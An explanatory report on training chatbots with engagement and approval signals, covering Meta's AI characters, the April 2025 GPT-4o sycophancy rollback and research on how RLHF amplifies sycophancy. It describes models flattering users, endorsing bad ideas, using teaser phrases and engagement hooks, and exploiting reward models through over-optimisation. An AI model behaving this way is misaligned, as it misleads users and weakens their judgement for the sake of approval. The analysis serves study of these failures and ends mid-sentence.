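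Users' reactions had a smaller role. Meta trained models to predict five of them: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user continues the conversation within 10 minutes. Meta kept only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, as extra scores for ranking answers in rejection sampling. The continuation score favours longer conversations, since a user who gets what they need and leaves counts as not continuing.

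Before live testing, judge models check candidates for a preachy tone, unnecessary refusals and breaches of a character's instructions, while simple programs count things like emojis and lists. In chats where staff and experts mildly provoked the characters, the share of answers that broke instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. On a broader set of conversations it fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions. Developers also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Most scores held up after launch, but one programming score fell from 70.0% in V8 to 55.8% in V14.

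The A/B test is the final measure of success. Meta typically gives the new version to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, then compares them over seven days. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

Because depth leaves out inactive users, changes in it can be misleading. Suppose 50 of 100 users are active and send 20 messages each. With a new version, they send just as many, and 10 more people become active and send 5 messages each. Average depth falls from 20 to 17.5, although nobody is using the product less. Losing those 10 people would raise it back to 20. Looking at breadth as well as depth helps developers spot such cases.

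### One rater or three

Meta tested whether it needed several raters for each comparison. Three people judged every pair in a sample of user conversations, and Meta trained reward models on different selections of their verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of the type that Meta used in reinforcement learning.

| Training labels from the experiment | Accuracy on one random rater's verdicts | Accuracy on unanimous verdicts |
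|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three verdicts, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random verdict per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on one rater's judgement per pair of responses worked as well as training on three judgements that agreed. This supports OpenAI's decision to pay for only one rater on most of InstructGPT's comparisons, at least for matters of taste. Meta's developers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement among raters.

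In testing, however, a developer who used only one rater's verdict per pair would have concluded that the extra training did almost nothing. If raters are unanimous on half the pairs and a model can only guess on the rest, a gain of 4 points on the unanimous pairs becomes 2 points overall, which is hard to distinguish from noise. So a company with a limited budget should probably use its second and third raters for the test set.

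### Reward models go stale

Raters' verdicts also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 predicted 72.5% of raters' choices in that month's batch of stored conversations, but only 57.2% in the batch of 18 October. It lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing in 25 days. On conversations that raters held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the level of chance.

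Adding the October batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch of stored conversations to 72.1% and lowered accuracy on September's by only a point. The instructions to raters had hardly changed, so the difference between the batches probably came from changes in the conversations and answers. Gao and colleagues' equations implied that fresh comparisons should help as a model moves away from its starting point, and Meta's figures show how soon a real product can need them.

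The choice of training prompts also matters. Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

### Eight public releases

The table shows how each public version changed engagement, along with its win rate, which is how often the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's. It lists separate win rates for conversations with the public (user traffic) and with the company's staff and contractors (internal traffic).

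| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

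Meta reports that seven of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth. Its detailed results show six, because V8's breadth fell slightly, and only V10, V11, V13 and V14 had statistically significant gains on both. That is still a good record, and the gains for V11 and V14 are far too large to be chance.

Image features also contributed to the gains, along with better conversation. V9 let users ask for images, and this alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, which was essentially all of V9's gain. V10 began sending images unprompted, which Meta calls the main cause of that version's improvement. These results provide little evidence about whether training on raters' preferences works.

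If each version's gain over the last had persisted, the eight changes would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. The true totals are probably lower, since users in a week-long test may engage more with a version because it is new, and companies that select versions by a noisy score tend to overestimate their gains. Meta attributes only part of the product's growth to the model updates.

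### V12

V12, released in November 2024, had the highest reward-model score on user traffic of any version, winning 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor. Among live users, however, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval roughly −5.6% to −0.2%). Because breadth was flat, an influx of light users is unlikely to explain the drop in depth. The drop was small and only just statistically significant, but the reward model had predicted the biggest improvement so far.

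Meta blames over-optimisation of the reward model. It also blames excessive emojis, but its results table shows emojis in 16.7% of V12's answers, a smaller share than in V8's.

V12's results on internal traffic were a warning before the live test. It won only 43.7% of comparisons, so by that measure it was worse than the version it replaced. The evaluation reward model, which compares answers side by side, made the same error as the training reward model. It gave V12 a 66.8% win rate on user traffic, its highest for any version.

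A milder version of the problem was visible before launch. From V2 to V7, human raters preferred each new version to the last 51.3% of the time on average, while the reward model scored it higher 56.3% of the time. Part of the gap arises because inconsistent raters pull the human win rate towards 50%. But if Meta's raters were as consistent as InstructGPT's were earlier estimated to be, each siding with the majority 84% of the time, that inconsistency would lower the reward model's 56.3% only to about 54.3%, still well above the human figure. Meta ran these human comparisons only before launch, and afterwards relied on reward models and engagement.

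After V12, the developers decided that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, ideally at 60%, and that a large gap between user and internal traffic should count as a red flag. Like the KL penalty, the ceiling on win rate limits how much one update can change the model, but people apply it to a finished candidate.

The evidence for setting the limit at exactly 65% is weak. Meta states that V13 to V15 stayed within it, but its table gives V14 a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. A strict 65% rule would have blocked both V14 and V11 (66.5%), the versions with the largest and second-largest gains in breadth. The gap between the two kinds of traffic separates V12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with 11 for V14, the next largest. Any rule of this kind is partly a guess because there is only one failure to learn from.

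Across all eight versions, the correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the change in depth is about 0.1, or about 0.5 without V12. Both estimates are very rough, but they are far below Han and colleagues' 0.95 for chatbots that hadn't been trained on predicted hearts.

### Why user signals stayed out of the reward

Meta decided that predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation were unsafe to add to the reward for reinforcement learning, even though in a small study they mostly favored the same versions as the raters' reward model. Its reason was four biases, which it describes without publishing measurements.

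The first is delayed feedback. A user asks a character to plan a birthday party, and the character asks how many guests are coming. The user answers, gets a plan and gives the plan a thumbs-up. The question made the plan better but received no credit, so the prediction model learns to score an immediate long answer above a short question.

Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides exchange thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to reward flattery and farewells. Heart reactions caused the same problem for Meta's main assistant.

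The other two biases come from the conversation around the answer, and can affect hearts too. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can predict reactions from the type of conversation alone. It can also use the user's mood in earlier messages.

This error is harmless when it raises every possible answer's score equally. But a chatbot's reply can change what kind of conversation it seems to be having. If romantic role-play gets more thumbs-up, a flirtatious reply to a homework question could score higher by making the exchange look romantic.

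Errors that depend on the conversation also matter whenever developers compare scores across prompts. Meta found this when it used its raters' reward model to pick difficult prompts by their low average scores. Long conversations scored lower regardless of quality, and romantic and role-play prompts ended up four times over-represented. The developers switched to picking prompts where the scores of several answers varied widely, which avoids comparing one conversation's scores with another's. The fixed score threshold in Meta's rejection sampling has a similar weakness, because if predicted thumbs ratings count towards it, conversations where users are already happy will supply more than their share of examples.

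Using these signals for rejection sampling is still safer than using them for reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling can only choose among answers that existing models have already written, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones and will exploit any errors in the prediction model that raise the reward.

### Emojis the reward model couldn't see

To test whether its reward model caused a chatbot to use more emojis, Meta removed every emoji from the text before the model scored it, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

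Meta attributes the habit to the conversation history, because language models imitate the style of earlier messages and the training prompts contained emojis. The developers therefore began cleaning the prompts as well. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another. Excited answers probably contain more emojis than calm ones, so if the reward model gave higher scores to excited wording, training would also increase emojis. A second run with emoji-free prompts would help separate the two explanations. Under either one, training can increase a feature even when it is hidden from the reward model.

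The developers now track such habits throughout training. They check whether an emoji or a stock phrase is more common in the answers raters chose than in those they rejected, and repeat the check on the answers kept in rejection sampling. This can catch a pattern before training amplifies it, but only if it is one the developers measure.

An average over all users can easily hide a reward model bias that affects one group. Meta's reward model scored English answers higher even when users wrote in Hindi, and the chatbot often replied to them in English. The developers found this by looking at failures in live conversations, then collected new comparisons to correct it. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

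### Engagement and users' interests

The A/B test revealed the problem with V12 because it measured live engagement separately from the reward model's score. It can't show whether engagement is itself a good measure, because breadth and depth rise both when a user practises Spanish with a character every evening and when a user cancels dinner with friends to keep talking to it.

None of Meta's other signals fills this gap. Raters choose the more engaging answer, the user-signal models predict thumbs ratings and further messages, and the judge models mostly check style, refusals and instruction-following. Separate safety classifiers block content that breaks Meta's rules, but a character can follow every rule and still encourage someone to depend on it. *CharacterFlywheel* lists well-being as one of the product's purposes but reports no measurement of it.

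Critics of engagement-driven design expect this to get worse. The blogger thezvi (2025), in *AI Companion Piece*, argues that companies will by default use personalisation to maximise engagement, as social media companies have. This is an industry forecast, not a finding about Meta's characters, but it fits the company's stated plans. GZERO Media reported that Meta wanted AI characters to make its platforms "more entertaining and engaging".

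The characters have also been criticised for their conversations with children. According to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*, an internal document revealed in 2025 showed that Meta's guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. Meta then announced that the chatbots would no longer discuss sensitive topics with teenagers. The guidelines were content rules, and nothing published shows that engagement training caused the conversations. But an engagement metric wouldn't have flagged them, because it counts a long chat as a success even if the chat is romantic and the user is a child.

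Meta presents its AI as a complement to human contact. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that technology will never replace real-life connections and "that's not our aim" (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). They announced that parents would be able to block characters or turn off one-on-one chats with them. In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause came days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta's platform had exposed children to sexual exploitation (Fortune, 2026). *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company gave parents a way to see the topics their children ask about in the Meta AI app, though not the conversations. These measures limit who can use the characters and let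 parents supervise, but they don't test whether a more engaging version is better for an adult.

Research hasn't settled whether companion chatbots harm users' well-being. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites studies that link companion use to greater loneliness, with growing emotional dependence in some users. It also cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey that followed users over time, found that people who used companions more at the start tended to use them more later, and that heavier later use went with lower well-being. The indirect associations between early use and later well-being were tiny (−0.02 to −0.03) and only just statistically significant, and there was no significant direct association. The survey measured later use and later well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have turned to the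 chatbots more.

Developers could at least check for behaviour designed to keep people talking. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a rubric for a judge model to flag cliffhangers, attempts to make users feel guilty for being away, and invitations to return that are unrelated to a task. Meta's list of its most significant offline metrics includes no equivalent. A version that gained 10% in depth while doubling its use of such tactics would warrant closer review before release.

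Meta is also unusually well placed to answer the causal question, because it already assigns users to versions at random. It could keep some groups on their versions for several months, then ask about loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups, with an 80% chance of success at the usual significance level, takes about

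2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

replies per group. People who felt worse might be less willing to reply, and the survey would have to follow up those who had stopped using the characters. For a product with millions of users, though, finding enough people would not be the hard part.

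## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In Meta's live test of V12, users engaged less with it than the reward model had predicted. Five months after V12's release, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, having found in a live test that users liked the new version. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, because it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

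User approval influenced both how OpenAI trained this version and its decision to release it. Most of the evidence comes from two posts the company published that week and from journalists who later interviewed its staff.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more proactive manner. It does not mention that OpenAI had started rewarding the model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

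Complaints began almost immediately. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" to ChatGPT, which replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI's staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday to restore the previous version. They changed the system prompt that night and began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

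OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May described the training and the decision to release the update.

### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape how the models behave. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not explain what the primary reward measures.

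An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody touches the primary reward itself. Someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan, and the model could give either a candid answer or an agreeable one. The primary reward scores the candid answer 0.8 and the agreeable one 0.5. The thumbs reward scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to thumbs, then

candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

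agreeable answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two are equal when 0.8w = 0.3, so the agreeable answer wins once thumbs have more than 37.5% of the weight.

| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

As the thumbs weight rises, the scores change gradually, but the model's behaviour may change abruptly. If the two answers start out equally probable and β = 0.02, the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty gives the candid answer a probability of about 95% at a thumbs weight of 30%, and only about 5% at 45%. A developer who raised the weight in small steps could see little change for a while and then a sudden shift in the model's personality.

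The same arithmetic helps explain why testing each change separately might not reveal the problem. Suppose each of three changes cut the candid answer's lead of 0.3 by 0.12. One change would leave it ahead by 0.18 and two by 0.06, but all three would put it behind by 0.06. OpenAI similarly reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

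Memory could also have contributed, because it gives the model more of a user's opinions to agree with. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran offline tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A small A/B test then measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

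None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The reporters' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees add some detail about how the version was chosen. Engineers trained many candidates with slightly different recipes, then kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A candidate that staff came to call HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

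If that is right, the outer loop failed to catch the sycophancy that training had produced and could also have added to it, because OpenAI trained the candidates partly on approval and then picked the one users liked most. Nobody outside the company can check how much the selection added, because OpenAI has not published sycophancy scores for the rejected candidates.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from people who had tried it, and later called that decision wrong.

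The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the fault. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told The New York Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI also acknowledged longer-running discussions about sycophancy in GPT-4o, and concerns raised in Slack may never have reached a formal test report. But if the employees are right, a more specific warning was available to the decision-makers than OpenAI's post suggests.

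Even a vague warning deserved more weight than it got. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of updates have a serious personality fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. Once they feel uneasy, the chance of a fault is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

A good A/B result lowers the probability that an update is faulty only if users like sound updates more often than faulty ones. If the fault is flattery, users may well like faulty updates at least as often, in which case a good result offers no reassurance.

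### Why the A/B test could not catch the mistake

As with Meta's heart reactions, an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings can show whether training increased them, but not whether they reliably indicate what helps users.

Suppose an update loses 1 thumbs-up per 1,000 answers because its advice is worse and gains 4 because it flatters users. The A/B test would show a net gain of 3. Testing more users would measure that gain more precisely but would not separate the effect of the flattery from that of the advice. Many of the harms would also appear too late to be measured, since someone who invests in a bad business plan is unlikely to find out it was bad during the test.

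OpenAI's test looked at side-by-side preferences and patterns of use as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But a user who enjoys being flattered will probably give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, prefer it in a direct comparison and return more often, so all three measures can be wrong in the same direction.

It is less obvious why users in the test liked a version that drew so many complaints after its release. Most users may have liked it while a minority hated it, which an average would hide. Or users may have enjoyed the compliments at first and grown tired of them with repetition. OpenAI's first post supports the second explanation, because in it the company admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The company did not publish the test's length or results, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is better.

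The complaints also contained information that the test had not collected. A screenshot of ChatGPT praising the idea of a soggy cereal cafe shows what was wrong with the response. If a user with a similar idea had given such praise a thumbs-up, the rating would have counted in the model's favour.

### What remains uncertain about the cause

It is plausible that training on thumbs ratings made GPT-4o sycophantic, but nobody has published evidence that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward, even though people often describe the incident as proof. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI named several changes that may each have played a part. It gave no reward weights and described no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward.

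For such an experiment, OpenAI could train a version with each of the 2³ = 8 on/off combinations of the three changes and measure each version's sycophancy. Removing only the thumbs reward would take one extra run, but the result could mislead if the changes interact. In the earlier example with three equal changes, removing any one of them would restore the candid answer, so each would look like the sole cause.

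Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their article is useful evidence of what people at the company concluded, but it contains no measurements either.

OpenAI returned to a version from late March that staff called GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left a milder form of the problem.

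OpenAI said the April update added the thumbs reward. If so, it can't explain the sycophancy in GG, or the emails Altman received in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

OpenAI's two posts leave some doubt about when the company began training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison was surprised that the April update appeared to be the first trained on them, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in the first post, OpenAI describes thumbs feedback as part of how it generally teaches its models and doesn't present it as new.

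### Earlier training on users' preferences

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, The Wall Street Journal, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the earlier sycophancy. People involved in training GPT-4o told the reporters that the model owed much of its popularity to a method called "local user preference optimization" (LUPO). ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on a distilled version of their choices.

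When users choose between two answers to the same prompt, their choices cancel out the effect of the prompt, as paid raters' comparisons do. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do not. But users may still prefer the more flattering answer.

Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Schechner and colleagues report that one of these versions nevertheless did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LM Arena, the public comparison site. One would expect this if the training had made the model more appealing without making it much more capable. LM Arena's visitors also choose between two answers, much as ChatGPT's users had, so the result was not an independent check.

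GPT-4o also brought more people to ChatGPT each day, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

The reporters' sources were anonymous, and the article gives no reward weights. It also uses "user signals" for both one-click ratings and side-by-side choices, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Still, the article is good evidence that the April update extended an existing practice of training on users' approval, and that the thumbs reward was only one part of it.

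Altman continued to favour training on user feedback after the incident. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, he declared a "code red". In a memo to staff, he made improving the model through "better use of user signals" the top priority and gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example of the aim. OpenAI told the reporters that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. A spokeswoman said the company balanced feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, which let it make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable.

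### What OpenAI changed

In its first post, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. In its second, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, improve its A/B tests and, in some cases, let volunteers try new versions first. It would explain known limitations when announcing even minor updates.

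There is good evidence that OpenAI added tests. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 included a sycophancy score, but OpenAI had also used such scores as a reward in training, so the result is less independent. In October, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that its standard safety tests would also cover emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide.

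OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that the share of answers that passed the new test for emotional reliance rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. On the mental-health test, it rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. A judge model graded the answers. The error rates do not represent those in ordinary traffic. OpenAI created the tests for the October launch, so the new version may suit them particularly well. Neither test measures ordinary flattery, such as praise for a bad business plan.

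OpenAI also began to look for bad answers during A/B tests. Its system card for GPT-5.1 includes early estimates of how often the new models gave undesired responses in sensitive situations during live testing. This is the most relevant fix for the April 2025 A/B test, because harmful answers are counted as harmful even if users liked them. Such answers are extremely rare, though, so a small test may produce too few to distinguish two versions.

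A lower score on the new tests does not automatically block a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1's fast model even though it scored slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on both mental health and emotional reliance. A drop that small may be acceptable or just noise.

There is much less evidence about rewards. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not disclose the old or new weight of user feedback, or how it measured usefulness. It also wrote that less time in the product was often a sign of success, but that it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a memo to staff set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

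OpenAI has only partly kept its promises about communication. Notes for a voice update in June 2025 listed known limitations, including occasional drops in audio quality. A change to ChatGPT's default models in August 2026 came with its own system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), whereas the April 2025 update had received a short paragraph. But the release notes for several changes to the models' style in 2026 describe only improvements and do not mention an opt-in early testing phase, though OpenAI had promised one only for some updates.

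The notes also don't show whether an expert tester's doubts have ever stopped a release. A company has little reason to announce a version it rejected, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence either way. The notes do show that OpenAI has corrected problems after release. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, within a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

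In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The company did not explain why the model used them. The model could have learned them from being rewarded when users continued a conversation, or from the many web pages that use them.

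## What models learn when approval is rewarded

The GPT-4o incident can't isolate the effect of rewarding users' approval. Controlled experiments show this effect more clearly because researchers choose what the training rewards and then see how the model changes.

### A mild taste for agreement

Training on approval can teach a model to flatter only if people prefer flattering answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. With the other features held equal, people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this match was consistently one of the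 most predictive features. But people were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

Training on such comparisons can therefore either increase or reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also found that the reward model sometimes scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one, and that people sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer too if it was convincingly written.

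The preference also looks small and inconsistent in later work. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public sets of comparisons, including one from Chatbot Arena, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding agreement does no harm in those cases, because the user is right.

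### What flattering advice does to people

Personal advice is harder to judge than a factual claim because there is no reference answer to check it against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

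The headline figure from Cheng, Lee and colleagues is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of the figures for their three datasets (48, 51 and 47), and a ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero by design. For the other two datasets, the rates leave out answers that took no clear side, which were the majority. In their 2025 preprint, they report that the models still endorsed users far more than people did when they counted those answers in other ways.

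The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows by how many points the sycophantic version changed their ratings on a seven-point scale.

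| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply significantly changed the effect on participants' judgement. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Users of the sycophantic chatbot often described it as fair or objective, about as often as users of the non-sycophantic one did, and people who mistake flattery for an honest assessment have no reason to rate it lower.

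The main weakness is the comparison with the non-sycophantic chatbot. According to the preprint, the researchers told that chatbot in the live study to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither condition represented the view that the user was partly right. The researchers also couldn't know who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts. The experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict sways people and that people rate favourable verdicts more highly, but they don't show how people would rate a balanced answer.

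### When training amplifies agreement

The rating gap in the live study was modest. Judging from the spread of the ratings, a random participant with the sycophantic chatbot would have rated its quality higher than a random participant with the other chatbot about 59% of the time. If a reward model treated that as a 59% preference for the agreeable answer, it would score that answer about 0.37 points higher. Under the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, with β = 0.1, even odds would then become odds of about 40 to 1 in favor of the agreeable answer.

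Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training has this effect. Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let M_agree be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, where r is an answer's reward, and M_correct the same average over the answers that correct the user. After ideal training, the share that agree is

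p × M_agree / (p × M_agree + (1 − p) × M_correct)

so agreement becomes more common exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. If training is light, meaning that β is large, the condition becomes simpler. Agreement then increases when the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones.

Heavier training can reverse the result, because the exponential then gives far more weight to the highest scores. Suppose the owner of the stained wool rug adds that bleach is surely safe on wool, and a fifth of the starting model's answers agree. Every answer that corrects the owner scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is unusually charming and scores 3, so agreeing answers average 0.3. Light training, with β = 2, cuts agreement from 20% to 17%. Heavier training, with β = 0.5, raises it to 58%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are in the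 charming style. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would have expected heavier training to reduce agreement too.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap back to the people who compare answers. The only pairs that matter are those with one agreeing and one correcting answer. If P is the share of people who choose the agreeing answer in such a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices, the average reward favours agreement when

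average of log(P / (1 − P)) > 0

The reward can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. If 60% of people choose the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, agreement wins about 54% of all comparisons. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are still slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward favours correction. The near-unanimous preference for correction in one pair outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine.

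Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to quiz questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and several public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

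The same training can make a model more or less sycophantic depending on the question. This is better than the most pessimistic reading of the GPT-4o episode, but a reward that favours the user's mistake a third of the time is still a poor training signal. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers instructed a model to write each kind of answer, and a chatbot without those instructions would produce a different mix. Their theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

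When judges can recognise the better answer, rewarding approval also rewards accuracy, which helps explain why people's verdicts have sometimes improved models. That may be why accuracy rose in Chandna and colleagues' repaired story experiment, and why Jin and colleagues' model improved after training on users' complaints. The evidence that rewarding approval reduces needless refusals is weaker. Meta's chatbot refused slightly fewer acceptable requests when trained with a small reward for predicted hearts, but its safety violations rose by a similar amount, so it may have become more willing to answer everything.

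Users may be more likely than paid raters to reward an answer that shares a false belief. Someone who asks a question based on a false belief probably holds it, while a paid rater who reads the same question might know that the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on people's ratings of answers to their own questions produces more sycophancy for this reason, but they haven't tested it.

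They also propose a correction, which is to subtract

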